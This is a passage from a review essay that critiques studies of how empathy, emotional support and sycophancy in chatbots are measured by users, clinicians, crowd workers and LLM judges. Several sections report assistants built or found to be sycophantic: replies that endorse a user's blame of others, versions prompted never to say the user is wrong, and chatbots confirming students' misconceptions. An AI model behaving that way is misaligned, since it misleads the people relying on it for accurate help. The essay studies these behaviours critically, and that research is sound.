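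EPITOME may not capture what the module added. In the human coaches' counts, nearly half of the responses are praise or questions about the coaching, and neither clearly fits any of EPITOME's three components. Li and colleagues treat praise as a form of interpretation, but "You are a fantastic mom", one of the examples in the module's instructions, shows no particular understanding of what someone feels. A clinician reading the transcripts might have seen a difference that EPITOME did not capture. Li and colleagues had people check conversations from a pilot study, but they report no figures.

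The judge also assessed longer exchanges than the forum replies EPITOME was made for. *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language* (2025) cites a 2023 finding that when models assess empathy, they tend to ignore what the other person wrote. A judge that did this would give credit for "This must be terrifying" even when the user was not frightened. Gemini 2.5 Pro is much more capable than the models of 2023, so this may have been a smaller problem here.

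### What users rated and remembered

The 13 users' average ratings were as follows. The first two rows come from a trust questionnaire with a longer scale, and the rest are out of 5.

| Rating | Non-empathetic | Standard | Empathetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic | 4.62 | 4.79 | 4.96 |
| Sincere | 4.55 | 4.93 | 5.04 |
| Advice was useful | 4.06 | 3.96 | 3.87 |
| Felt interested | 3.86 | 3.79 | 3.78 |
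| Helped relieve stress | 3.72 | 3.36 | 3.22 |
| Overall satisfaction | 3.93 | 3.89 | 3.83 |

None of the differences between these averages was statistically significant. Still, the empathy ratings fall in the order the designers intended, which counts somewhat against the claim that users couldn't perceive the difference. A halo effect doesn't easily explain this order, because users were slightly less satisfied with the warmer versions.

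Users' empathy ratings for the coldest and warmest versions differed by 0.34 points on average. If we treat the two averages as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.7 to 1.4, though a proper calculation could give a narrower one because the same people rated both versions. The results are therefore compatible with users perceiving no difference or a large one. Familiarity may have mattered more than the version, since empathy ratings rose by about 0.24 points with each week of the study (p = .053), whichever coach people were using.

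The better evidence that people missed the difference comes from interviews with nine participants at the end of the study. Li and colleagues write that many had not noticed it, but don't say how many. One "did not really care about it being empathetic", and another hadn't thought the study was about empathy. But at least three commented on the empathetic version. One noticed that it used more words and seemed more caring. Another generally enjoyed it but found its questions overwhelming when very stressed. The third said it seemed to be listening, which made him more receptive to its suggestions.

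The interviewers asked whether the coach had differed from week to week, so users' answers depended partly on memory. A user could have found the coach warm one week and businesslike another without comparing the two.

### Steps, intentions and drop-out

Participants' reported daily steps rose by about 69 with each day of the study (p = .001). Li and colleagues found this rise with all three versions of the coach, and suggest that people kept going because they knew the coach would ask. Average daily steps were 4,741 with the non-empathetic coach, 5,217 with the standard one and 4,885 with the empathetic one. Within a typical week, steps fell by 96 with the non-empathetic coach and rose by 82 with the standard one and 99 with the empathetic one. None of the differences between versions was statistically significant, and the weekly changes varied by far more than the gaps between versions.

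The main evidence for a benefit comes from a statistical model of how ratings changed over the six weeks. Ratings of intention to follow the advice (p = .031) and confidence in being able to follow it (p = .047) each improved 0.011 points a day faster with the empathetic coach than with the non-empathetic one.

Over 42 days, 0.011 points a day adds up to nearly half a point on a five-point scale, but each person used the empathetic coach for only two separate weeks, three weeks apart. The model compares how ratings changed between those weeks with how they changed between the non-empathetic weeks. Average intention was lower with the empathetic coach (4.23 against 4.36). Given that average gap and the daily difference of 0.011, the empathetic coach would have started about 0.36 points behind and finished about 0.10 ahead.

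"Faster" may also mean only that intention didn't decline. The paper gives the underlying trend in intention as −0.09 points a day. This is probably a misprint for −0.009, since it would lower intention by nearly four points on a five-point scale in six weeks. If so, intention fell slightly with the non-empathetic coach and stayed about level with the empathetic one.

The two p-values are also fragile, because comparing two warmer versions with the cold one on four outcomes gave eight chances to find a difference in trend. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of .05 by the number of tests, would require a p-value below about .006, and both are well above that. Li and colleagues applied this correction to the judge's scores but do not report one for these trends.

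Eighteen people did not complete the six weeks. Nine of them had their last conversation with the non-empathetic coach, six with the standard one and three with the empathetic one. If the version had nothing to do with leaving, a split at least this uneven would still occur more than one time in five. But if the non-empathetic coach did make people leave, its ratings would come disproportionately from people who didn't mind it, and the study would understate how much users disliked it.

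### Whether unnoticed empathy helped

Li and colleagues conclude that users may benefit from empathy without consciously detecting it. They draw on a theory of persuasion in which people respond to cues such as tone without thinking about them. This is possible, and it would be important for evaluation, because a developer who dropped a behaviour that users never mentioned might be dropping something that helped them. But the conclusion requires that the empathy helped, that people didn't notice it, and that it helped the people who didn't notice. The first two are uncertain, and the study didn't test the third. The participant who found himself more receptive to the coach's suggestions had noticed the empathy, and any benefit could have come from people like him.

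The correlations between the judge's scores and users' reports are weak and inconclusive. Across the 237 conversations, stronger emotional reactions from the coach correlated with higher ratings of usefulness (0.25), intention (0.16) and confidence (0.14), and stronger interpretation correlated with usefulness (0.14). The largest correlation accounts for only about 6% of the variation. The p-values were calculated as if the conversations were independent, but at most 33 people held them.

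It's also unclear whether the coach's warmth made users more confident. A user who reports a good week gives the coach something to be warm about, and also has reason to feel confident. The experiment is better evidence of cause and effect because it varied the coach's warmth directly. The warmer versions got slightly lower ratings for usefulness, but the study was too small to show much.

Other studies of exercise chatbots fit the more ordinary explanation that people respond to warmth they perceive. CHATR Lab's *New Publication in DIGITAL HEALTH* describes a one-week trial that randomly assigned 36 people to a chatbot that tried to build a relationship or to one that didn't. Phone pedometers showed that the first group kept up its steps, while the second group's steps fell on the last day. The first group also reported a stronger bond with the chatbot. *Relational Chatbots in Fostering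 Human-Chatbot Relationships for Health Behavior Change* reports that relationship-building behaviour made people perceive the chatbot as warmer, which in turn raised their intention to exercise. Neither result rules out a further effect that users miss, and building a relationship involves more than empathy.

A convincing study of unnoticed empathy would need hundreds of people, automatic step counts and a main outcome chosen in advance. It would also need to keep the advice and the length of the messages the same, because the empathetic coach sometimes prolonged conversations and any benefit could have come from the extra attention. Li and colleagues suggest writing each reply once, then rewording it for each level of empathy. Clinicians who didn't know which version they were reading could then code a sample of the transcripts.

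Researchers could test whether participants notice the warmth by asking each one which of two weeks had the warmer coach. People who can't tell should be right about half the time. To claim that the versions seemed equally empathetic, researchers would need an equivalence test and far more than 13 people. To show that unnoticed empathy helps, they would then have to find that the warm version improved behaviour among the people who couldn't tell the difference. One question per person wouldn't be enough to identify this group, because some people who noticed the warmth would answer wrongly and be included in it. Asking each person several times would reduce that error.

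### Experts, crowd workers and models as judges of empathy

Li and colleagues took their judge's prompt from a study by Kumar and colleagues. They also cite that study's finding that crowd workers and experts judge empathy differently to explain why their own users, who had little training in psychology, did not notice the coach's empathy.

Kumar and colleagues drew 50 conversations from each of four collections, each with its own set of questions. The experts agreed with each other more on some collections than on others.

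| Collection | Conversations | Mean kappa between experts |
|---|---|---|
| Empathetic Dialogues | Crowd workers talking about a situation that fits a given emotion | 0.41 |
| EPITOME | A post on a mental-health forum on Reddit and one reply | 0.46 |
| Perceived Empathy | A person's account of a difficult situation and one written reply | 0.60 |
| Lend an Ear | Four-minute chats about a trouble at work | 0.55 |

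The experts were two senior professors of communication and a junior scholar who had trained with one of them, and all three co-wrote the paper. They worked without the rounds of joint practice usual for coders, so Kumar and colleagues regard their agreement as a lower limit on what experts could achieve.

One expert seems to account for the low agreement on EPITOME's interpretation component. Kappa was 0.62 between the other two experts but only 0.26 and 0.29 for the pairs that included this one, who had apparently read the question differently. The pattern was similar for whether a supporter validated the other person's emotions (0.58, 0.39 and 0.25). Kumar and colleagues explain that such questions require guessing what the speaker intended or how the listener felt. This is unfortunate for the coaching study, because interpretation is the component on which the empathetic coach had its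 slight, non-significant lead over the standard one.

Experts can also fail to judge qualities separately. In the Perceived Empathy collection they rated, among other things, how much a reply would make someone feel understood, validated, accepted and cared for. For eight of the nine questions, their answers to the other questions accounted for more than 90% of the variation in their ratings. Kumar and colleagues call these questions redundant. The halo effect could produce the same pattern, and training evidently doesn't prevent it.

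The LLM judge had some advantages over the crowd. Its prompt included guidance on empathic communication, based on the researchers' reading of the literature, and three expert-scored examples from each collection. Most crowd workers had much less help. Kumar and colleagues also compared the judge with the median of the three experts' scores, which is steadier than any single expert's, so the judge's agreement of 0.60 is slightly inflated compared with the 0.58 between individual experts. Still, across the 21 questions, the judge's agreement with the experts correlated at 0.67 with the experts' agreement with each other, compared with 0.17 for the crowd.

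On EPITOME, the judge's kappa with the experts was 0.64 for emotional reactions, 0.76 for exploration and 0.59 for interpretation. (A supplementary table gives 0.46 for emotional reactions with the same model and style of prompt, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy.) These figures are respectable, but the supporters in all four collections were human. Kumar and colleagues did not test the judge on a chatbot's replies, which Li and colleagues used it to assess.

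The crowd's figure for emotional reactions, which cover warmth and concern, was 0.70. This was higher than the judge's figure or that of any pair of experts, and it was the crowd's best result by some way. The study therefore gives little reason to think that people without clinical training can't recognise warmth in a message. A likelier explanation for the coaching result is that the users weren't looking for warmth. They had come for help with exercise, and people who answered the screening survey tended to prefer a direct coach to an empathetic one.

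Crowd workers were worse than experts at telling real understanding from its appearance. They found strong interpretation in 50% of the EPITOME replies, while the experts found it in 20%. In one Lend an Ear chat, a supporter answered a complaint with a remark beginning "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treated the person's trouble as something everyone has. One crowd worker agreed, but another thought it validated the person's emotions and a third thought it showed understanding. In 48% of the chats that the experts found dismissive, at least one crowd worker saw validation or understanding. Two experts never contradicted each other in this way.

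GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were also weak judges of dismissiveness, agreeing with the experts no better than Gemini did (kappas from 0.05 to 0.14).

A chatbot can also validate too much. In Northwestern University's *What chatbots can teach humans about empathy* (2026), study co-author Matthew Groh gives the example of a chatbot that avoids a hard truth by telling someone they did everything right. He thinks models still have to learn from human experts when to confront people. EPITOME has no penalty for such reassurance, and the reply can earn full marks for interpretation if it also names the person's feelings.

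## Emotional support judged by clinicians and by lay people

A reply can comfort someone while also agreeing that their sister, boss or partner is to blame. EPITOME doesn't measure that agreement. Chi and colleagues worked with a clinical psychologist on a scheme that measures it, then tested whether people without clinical training notice such agreement.

### Soothing, reframing and endorsing

Scores on the scheme's nine behaviours fell into three groups of three, which Chi and colleagues call Soothe, Reframe and Endorse. Suppose someone writes, "My sister forgot my birthday. She obviously doesn't care about me." Each of these invented replies belongs mainly to one group.

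| Group | Behaviours | Invented reply |
|---|---|---|
| *Soothe* | Calling the person's feelings understandable, calming them, affirming their worth | "What a lonely day. Of course it hurt." |
| *Reframe* | Offering another interpretation, explaining the psychology, disagreeing about blame | "She may have lost track of the date, which wouldn't mean she doesn't care." |
| *Endorse* | Agreeing about causes or motives, agreeing about blame, raising the emotional temperature | "She knew what day it was. She just doesn't care about you." |

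A single reply can soothe, reframe and endorse. Across the replies in the study, Endorse had almost no correlation with Soothe (0.04) or Reframe (−0.10), so a comforting tone doesn't predict whether a reply also takes the person's side.

Endorsing can be right, since the sister may really not care. Chi and colleagues accept that agreement can be right when someone has a genuine grievance, and they did not measure whether endorsing harmed anyone. Endorsing can also be unflattering. If a person writes that a quarrel was entirely their own fault, a reply that agrees counts as endorsing, while "You didn't do anything wrong here" counts as reframing.

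### Replies from a friend and from a therapist

Chi and colleagues took 2,991 posts from four Reddit communities, two for venting and two for asking advice. GPT-5.6 Luna answered each post three times, once with no special instruction, once as a close friend of the writer and once as the writer's licensed therapist. Two LLM judges, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, scored the replies, and 8,930 replies received usable scores from both. The table shows how far each role moved the average score from the default, in standard deviations.

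| Role | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | +0.35 | −0.08 | +0.21 |
| Therapist | +0.48 | +0.22 | −0.10 |

Both roles made the replies more soothing, but they shifted reframing and endorsement in opposite directions. The shifts were modest. The friend agreed with the writer about causes or motives 13 percentage points more often than the therapist did, and about blame 7 points more often. The two roles hardly differed in how often they intensified the emotion, so the friend's extra endorsement was mostly calm in tone.

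Differences in length don't explain the gap in endorsement between friend and therapist, which grew from about 0.31 to 0.43 standard deviations when Chi and colleagues adjusted for length. The gap in reframing shrank from 0.30 to 0.17, and the therapist no longer soothed more than the friend. Venting posts drew more endorsement than requests for advice, and the gap in endorsement between friend and therapist was wider for them. An assistant that plays a friend to someone who is venting is therefore most likely to endorse.

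### Two coders and 94 lay raters

To check the LLM judges, Chi and colleagues recruited two clinically trained coders from their university's professional counselling programme. Each coded 60 replies to 20 of the posts without knowing the role or the judges' scores. The researchers had used Qwen's scores to pick replies that ranged from low to high endorsement.

They then recruited 94 American adults through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Each person read one post and its three replies in random order, looked for the nine behaviours using a simplified version of the scheme, and rated how helpful and desirable each reply was. About three people rated each of 90 replies, including the 60 that the coders had scored.

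| Whose scores | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coder and the other | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3.8-Max and the coders' average | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 and the coders' average | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Lay average and the coders' average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| One lay rater and another | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

The last row gives intraclass correlations and the others weighted kappas.

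Chi and colleagues also looked at the 30 cases where both coders had marked an endorsing behaviour as present. A majority of the lay raters saw the behaviour in 18 of them, a sensitivity of 60%. Specificity was 86%, so lay raters seldom reported endorsement where both coders saw none.

The lay raters found the replies about equally helpful. On a scale from 0 to 4, the default replies averaged 2.73, the friend's 2.87 and the therapist's 2.78. The estimated difference between friend and therapist was 0.10 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.27. This interval is well within the ±0.50 bounds that the researchers had set in advance for treating the two as equivalent. The raters identified the correct role 48% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, mainly because they recognised the therapist.

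Chi and colleagues conclude that preference-based evaluations can miss endorsement, because people may not notice it in a reply they find helpful.

### Do lay people miss endorsement in particular?

The 95% confidence interval for the 60% figure runs from 42% to 75%. Even this range is probably too narrow, because the 30 cases are individual behaviours, and up to three of them could come from the same reply.

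Comparing endorsement with the other two groups of behaviours reveals a bigger problem for the claim. Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 roughly measures how well raters can tell whether a behaviour is present. Guessing scores 0 and perfect judgement scores 1.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Sum minus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soothe | 86% | 59% | 0.45 |
| Reframe | 67% | 80% | 0.47 |
| Endorse | 60% | 86% | 0.46 |

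By this measure, lay raters detected all three about equally well, but how readily they said yes varied. They reported soothing freely, which caught most of the real cases along with many false ones, and were more cautious about reporting endorsement. The cases of endorsement they missed still matter to a developer who wants to catch it, but the misses may be due more to this caution than to an inability to perceive endorsement. Flagging a reply whenever any one of the three raters saw endorsement would have caught more of it but also produced more false alarms.

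Lay raters' scores for endorsement were also extremely noisy. An individual reliability of 0.08 gives the average of three raters a reliability of about 0.21. The coders, who agreed with each other at only 0.40, have an average with a reliability of about 0.57. Even if both groups were judging exactly the same thing, scores this noisy should correlate at only about

$$\sqrt{0.21 \times 0.57} \approx 0.34$$

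The observed agreement of 0.41 is no lower. These are rough estimates from small samples (the interval for the coders' 0.40 runs from 0.04 to 0.64), but they don't suggest that lay people and coders understood endorsement differently. If the reliability of a single lay rater is 0.08, the average of about 15 lay raters would be as reliable as the average of the two coders.

The coding scheme may also have created some of the misses. Coders should mark a reply as endorsing the person's view of someone's motives only if it states those motives as fact. But the lowest strength on the scale, 1, is labelled "No endorsement" and is for replies that only attribute the view to the person, such as "So from where you're standing, it felt deliberate". An example in the LLM judges' instructions marks such a reply as endorsing, with a strength of 1. If the human coders did the same, a lay rater who saw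 no endorsement there was arguably right but was counted as having missed it.

The LLM judges' results are better evidence for Chi and colleagues' view. Both judges matched the coders on endorsement much more closely than the lay average did, so the replies must have contained evidence that three lay readers missed. However, the judges had the full scheme with its examples, while the lay raters had the simplified one.

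The helpfulness ratings are compatible with people noticing the endorsement and not minding it, or even liking it. The friend's replies were only about 0.31 standard deviations higher in endorsement than the therapist's. If a whole standard deviation of endorsement made a reply seem 0.3 points more helpful, the friend would have come out about 0.1 points ahead, as it did. The friend's lead in desirability was larger, at 2.93 to 2.67, but the three roles did not differ significantly. Comparing each reply's endorsement score with its helpfulness rating would be a more direct test, but Chi and colleagues don't report that comparison.

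Despite its title, *What Users Cannot See* used lay raters who were onlookers reading strangers' posts. The person whose sister forgot the birthday might be less likely than these raters to notice endorsement, because "she doesn't care about you" sounds to them like a fact. They might also be more likely to notice it, because they know the sister and can tell when the assistant is guessing. Endorsement of this kind is close to sycophancy, which other researchers have studied in live conversations, but this study did not ask the people who wrote the posts.

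Having three untrained readers judge each reply is therefore a poor way to check for endorsement. The study doesn't show that lay people can't recognise endorsement, or that they recognise it less well than they recognise comfort.

### Psychiatrists with different standards

Clinicians may not agree closely enough to provide a standard for measuring what lay people miss. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 replies from four language models to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, delusions and ADHD. After a 90-minute group session on using the scales, the psychiatrists separately scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. Agreement was poor on all eight, with single-rater intraclass correlations ranging from 0.09 for boundaries (being clear about the model's limits) to 0.30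 for active listening.

In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described different priorities. One asked first whether a reply could hurt someone, and gave the highest ratings, averaging 4.19. Another cared most whether the person would go on to seek help, and averaged 3.76. The third stressed the user's culture and circumstances, and averaged 3.64. Jafari and colleagues argue that the three priorities reflect coherent clinical philosophies, so averaging the ratings produces a standard none of the psychiatrists holds. They doubt that more joint practice would help, since it might only teach experts to conform.

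The paper's main example is the ratings for boundaries. The culturally minded psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, explaining that a high mark required the model to remind the user that it was an AI and not a professional. The safety-minded psychiatrist was satisfied if a reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Their average ratings were 2.13 and 3.82, respectively.

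This is a real disagreement about what an AI ought to say, but the scale made it worse. A score of 4 requires a "clear role statement", and the culturally minded psychiatrist may have read that more literally. If the question had been whether the reply included a statement that it came from an AI, the two would probably have agreed nearly every time. They could then have argued separately about whether it should include one.

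The harm ratings also fit the account of three philosophies less well than Jafari and colleagues suggest. The culturally minded psychiatrist gave the highest average scores for severity and likelihood of harm (4.73 and 4.78), which they interpret as a sign that this psychiatrist saw the most danger. But on the paper's scale, 5 means no foreseeable harm. If the psychiatrist used the scale as printed, this rater, the strictest overall, thought the replies were the least harmful. And with only one psychiatrist for each outlook, the study can't separate the effect of a clinical philosophy from one person's rating habits.

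### How much agreement depends on the rubric

Other studies suggest that clinicians agree more when they have more specific questions and more training. VERA-MH is a test of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) describes an early trial in which 15 clinicians with limited training gave matching ratings only 36% to 48% of the time, depending on the question. The developers then made the rubric clearer. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), Bentley, Belli and colleagues trained six clinicians, gave them a form with 30 specific items, and had three of them rate each of 90 simulated conversations. Agreement among the clinicians, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.77, and an LLM judge agreed with their consensus at 0.81.

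All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the test. Their agreement shows that colleagues can learn to apply one set of rules in the same way, but clinicians elsewhere might not accept those rules. The observers in Chu and colleagues' study of search conversations also learned to agree almost perfectly, but their judgements did not get much closer to what users felt.

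Practice doesn't always produce this much agreement. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test of chatbots' conversations with adolescents, the clinicians had two calibration sessions and reached an alpha of 0.55. The paper attributes the remaining disagreement to real differences in judgement about when a safety rule applies. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.41 between two clinicians' ratings of concerning behaviour in the same chatbot reply. A clinician's ratings correlated slightly better with an LLM judge's, at 0.49.

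In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable. How far this exceeds chance depends on how often they approved of the replies, which OpenAI doesn't state. At 74% agreement, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be 0.48 if the clinicians approved of half the replies, but only 0.19 if they approved of 80%.

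A kappa of 0.40 between Chi and colleagues' two coders on endorsement is therefore not unusual. It is still disappointing, because they were judging whether a reply contained a behaviour, which should be easier to agree on than whether the reply was good. The same coders reached 0.80 on soothing. Endorsement seems to be hard for trained readers to judge too, perhaps because they must decide whether the person's view was already established or only a guess that the reply treated as fact.

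### Therapists and lay people rating the same answers

Therapists and lay people can agree when they are asked simply how good an answer is. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, took 90 questions from Counsel Chat, a public website where licensed therapists answer questions about mental health. They paired one therapist's answer to each question with one from ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama. 150 lay people and 23 licensed therapists each rated both answers to three questions, without being told that a machine had written any of them.

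The lay raters preferred the models' answers on every measure: clarity, answering the question, encouragement, respect and overall liking. The therapists also leaned towards the models' answers on all of these measures, and found them more professionally acceptable. The therapists' results are weaker because there were so few therapists. Only three of the 18 comparisons meet the strict significance threshold of 0.001 that Wang and colleagues use to allow for multiple tests.

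Both groups were onlookers, so a difference between them would have suggested that expertise mattered. Wang and colleagues don't test the difference between the groups, but expertise evidently didn't reverse the preference.

This doesn't contradict Chi and colleagues, whose coders looked for particular behaviours and did not rate helpfulness. Those coders might have found the friend's replies just as helpful as the lay raters did. Wang and colleagues' therapists might also have found plenty of endorsement in the answers they liked if asked to look for it. Having clinicians rate a chatbot doesn't guarantee a clinical check if the form only asks whether they like the answer.

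Liking a chatbot's answer also did not necessarily mean wanting help from a chatbot. About three quarters of the lay participants said they would rather take a mental health question to a human therapist (the paper gives both 74% and 76%), and none strongly preferred a chatbot. Only about a quarter of the therapists would recommend chatbots to patients even for general information, and 70% were extremely unlikely to recommend them for the kind of advice given in therapy sessions. A person can like a chatbot's answer and still want help from someone who knows them and is accountable for the advice.

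The comparison somewhat favours the models, because the therapists had written short public answers to strangers, which is not how they work with patients, and the models wrote longer answers. Wang and colleagues checked beforehand that none of the answers contained harmful content, so the ratings are little evidence of how either group of raters would react to a dangerous reply.

### Peer supporters and the professionals who reviewed them

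In *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (Sim, Lee and Choo, 2025), an AI played the person in distress rather than the supporter. Twelve peer supporters in Singapore, who were trained but mostly had no professional qualification, each chatted for about half an hour with a simulated client running on GPT-4o. Six mental health professionals, including counsellors and a clinical psychologist, then each watched recordings of two sessions.

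The supporters and professionals both rated the client, and agreed in only five of the 12 sessions on whether it seemed natural (kappa = −0.24). Their ratings correlated at 0.20 for how human it seemed and 0.18 for how realistic. The supporters rated it more realistic on average (4.8 out of 7, against the professionals' 3.8), but the professionals called it natural slightly more often (in eight sessions, against seven). The supporters were therefore not consistently more favourable, although Sim and colleagues write that they were. With 12 pairs of ratings, a correlation of 0.20 is compatible with anything from a moderate negative relationship to a strong positive one. Each session also had just one professional reviewer, so a difference in ratings could reflect a strict reviewer rather than a real difference between the groups.

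One supporter described trying, largely subconsciously, to make the client feel that they were "in it together", and Sim and colleagues report that supporters avoided giving advice. But the professional who reviewed that session thought it moved too fast and resembled coaching. Across the sessions, the professionals often found that supporters gave advice before they understood the problem, or assumed feelings the client hadn't expressed. They also found that supporters missed warning signs, as when the client wrote of wanting to "escape from all these". One reviewer found the replies so scripted that they wondered whether the supporter was an AI.

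The supporters and the professional reviewers differed both in expertise and in whether they took part in the chats. Whatever their training, a supporter composing the next message has less attention to spare for warning signs than a reviewer watching a recording. Professionals might also have missed some of the signs if they had held the same chats.

Sim and colleagues do not treat the professionals' judgements as the correct standard. Peer supporters value shared experience and practical help, so a personal story or an early suggestion may be a mistake in counselling but normal between peers. The researchers also argue that professional norms draw heavily on Western therapy, whereas people in Singapore often express distress indirectly. This is a fair defence of early advice, but a weaker defence of overlooking a possible sign of suicidal thoughts. The client was a program, so there was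 no real client to say whether the advice had helped.

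## An accuracy-first assistant that users rated less respectful

The lay raters who missed endorsement in Chi and colleagues' study were reading replies to strangers. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had people talk to the assistant themselves. They studied *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with, flattering or validating the user beyond what the facts warrant. At Duke University, they made four versions of one assistant, measured how sycophantic each was on benchmarks, and then let 398 people use them. The version that best resisted pressure to give up correct answers got the lowest ratings.

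### Four versions of one model

All four versions ran on GPT-5.4-mini and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message. The *objective* version was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, push back directly on mistakes and change its position only for a good reason. It was also told to be "direct and respectful, not combative", to skip unnecessary praise and to be brief. The *baseline* had no such prompt. The mildly sycophantic version was told to begin by agreeing, raise any concerns gently and move towards the user's view if the user pushed back. The strongly sycophantic version was told never to say that the user was wrong, even when it had information to the contrary.

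In one benchmark, a user states an opinion about language-technology research and then asks a question with two possible answers. An assistant that ignored the opinion would give the answer that matches it about half the time. The objective version gave the matching answer 54.8% of the time, the baseline 71.7% and the strongly sycophantic version 89.5%.

| | Objective | Baseline | Mildly sycophantic | Strongly sycophantic |
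|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validated the user | 50 | 78 | 94 | 94 |
| Accepted the user's framing of a situation | 20 | 50 | 59 | 72 |
| Cleared both parties when each told the same quarrel | 19 | 25 | 41 | 63 |
| Gave warmer feedback on work the user said they liked | 65 | 95 | 92 | 90 |
| Correct on general-knowledge questions | 53.0 | 54.3 | 53.6 | 53.6 |
| Correct after a user kept insisting on another answer | 81.9 | 59.6 | 44.7 | 8.7 |

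The versions mostly behaved as designed, although the baseline was already quite sycophantic and was the most easily swayed by a user's liking for a piece of work. The objective version was no better at general knowledge than the others. It was more accurate when a simulated user argued for a wrong answer, so "accuracy" here mainly means keeping a correct answer under pressure.

### Policy discussions and emails

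In the first user study, 200 people each discussed three proposals with one version of the assistant. The proposals were stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. After each discussion, participants rated, on a five-point scale, how far they agreed that the assistant had treated their viewpoint respectfully, that they trusted its information and reasoning, and that they were satisfied with the conversation.

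The objective version averaged 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic one. It averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, while the baseline scored highest on both, at 4.41 and 4.26. The next table shows how far the objective version fell below each of the others, after adjusting for the topic and for the participant's initial opinion, confidence and familiarity with the topic.

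| | Below baseline | Below mildly sycophantic | Below strongly sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Satisfaction | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.52 |

All six differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001 for respect, p < 0.01 for satisfaction). Trust was 0.52 points lower than for the baseline (p = 0.0007).

Making the assistant more sycophantic than the baseline did not significantly change its ratings for respect or satisfaction. Subtracting the columns puts the strongly sycophantic version 0.03 points above the baseline for respect and 0.12 below it for satisfaction, and the mildly sycophantic version 0.07 and 0.17 below. The estimates in the table have margins of error of about a quarter of a point. If the same is true of these differences, sycophancy could still have raised ratings for respect slightly, but probably by no more than 0.3 points. The baseline already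 averaged about 4.4 out of 5 for respect, which left little room for improvement.

A developer who saw only these ratings would have no reason to prefer the baseline to the strongly sycophantic version, even though the baseline still gave the correct answer 59.6% of the time under pressure and the sycophantic version did so 8.7% of the time.

Participants changed their opinion rating in 36% to 39% of discussions, whichever version they used (p = 0.67). But people who talked to the objective version moved 0.36 points further towards disagreeing with the proposal than the baseline's users did (p = 0.002). They also lost confidence in their opinion more often, in 13.9% of discussions, compared with 3.6% for the baseline. That difference is less certain, because the overall test across the four versions narrowly missed significance after correction (p = 0.056). The strongly sycophantic version's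 users lost confidence in 9.7% of discussions, which would be surprising if agreement keeps people confident.

In the second study, 198 other people wrote two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. They wrote a first draft alone, got at least two rounds of feedback from one version of the assistant, and revised the draft themselves. A language model graded the drafts from 0 to 5 without knowing which version had given the feedback. The average improvement was 0.34 points with the objective version, 0.29 with the baseline, 0.32 with the mildly sycophantic version and 0.24 with the strongly sycophantic one. Final quality did not differ significantly between versions (p = 0.96), although users of the objective version added about 15 words to their drafts and users of the mildly sycophantic version added only 7.

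This is weak evidence that sycophancy makes no difference to writing. The confidence intervals allow a version to differ from the baseline by up to 0.2 points, two thirds of the average improvement of 0.30. The task was probably easy for many participants, since 64% rated their English as advanced. All four versions also had the same extra instructions to identify problems in the draft and explain how to improve it. The strongly sycophantic version therefore had instructions both to criticise and not to criticise, a combination the benchmarks did not test. These participants didn't rate the assistant for respect, trust or satisfaction, so the study can't show whether the objective version's feedback was unpopular with them too.

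### What the low ratings could mean

Naveed and Fain call their main result an accuracy-approval gap. The accuracy figures come from benchmark questions and a simulated user, while the approval ratings come from conversations about policy, in which much of the disagreement was over questions with no correct answer. The study didn't measure accuracy in the participants' own conversations. Users may have failed to notice that the objective version was more accurate, or it may have been no more accurate than the baseline in those conversations if nobody tried to argue it out of a fact. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they can't tell whether users would prefer less accurate answers. They could learn more by checking the factual claims in the transcripts.

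Users evidently noticed a difference in the objective version, and their lower ratings for respect may accurately describe how it treated people's views. It was built to push back and leave out praise. On the benchmarks, it validated people less than the baseline did and avoided direct disagreement in 54% of replies, compared with the baseline's 81%. Its average respect rating of 3.66 is still on the favourable side of the scale, so "less respectful" doesn't mean that users found it rude.

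Even the lower trust may not have been a mistake. The objective version's prompt suggested phrases such as "you may want to verify this", and a user who read that and then reported trusting the information a little less would be responding reasonably to the advice.

Another possibility is that users disliked being disagreed with, however politely. The study can't separate this from a dislike of the assistant's manner, because the prompts changed its manner and its tendency to disagree together. The questionnaire also included questions about whether the assistant had considered several perspectives fairly and encouraged the user to consider other viewpoints, but the published results cover only respect, trust and satisfaction. High scores on those questions would suggest that users saw the challenge to their views as useful but still disliked something about it. To separate manner from disagreement,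 researchers need to test an assistant that disagrees warmly and another that agrees coldly.

### Accuracy and approval in the same task

Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, measured performance and ratings in the same task. They had 24 machine-learning novices, all students, try to fix two faulty machine-learning programs, using a sycophantic chatbot for one and a less sycophantic chatbot for the other. The researchers designed the chatbots to differ only when a student had a misconception. The sycophantic chatbot confirmed the misconception, while the other pleasantly corrected it with remarks like "Great idea, but let's correct some misconceptions".

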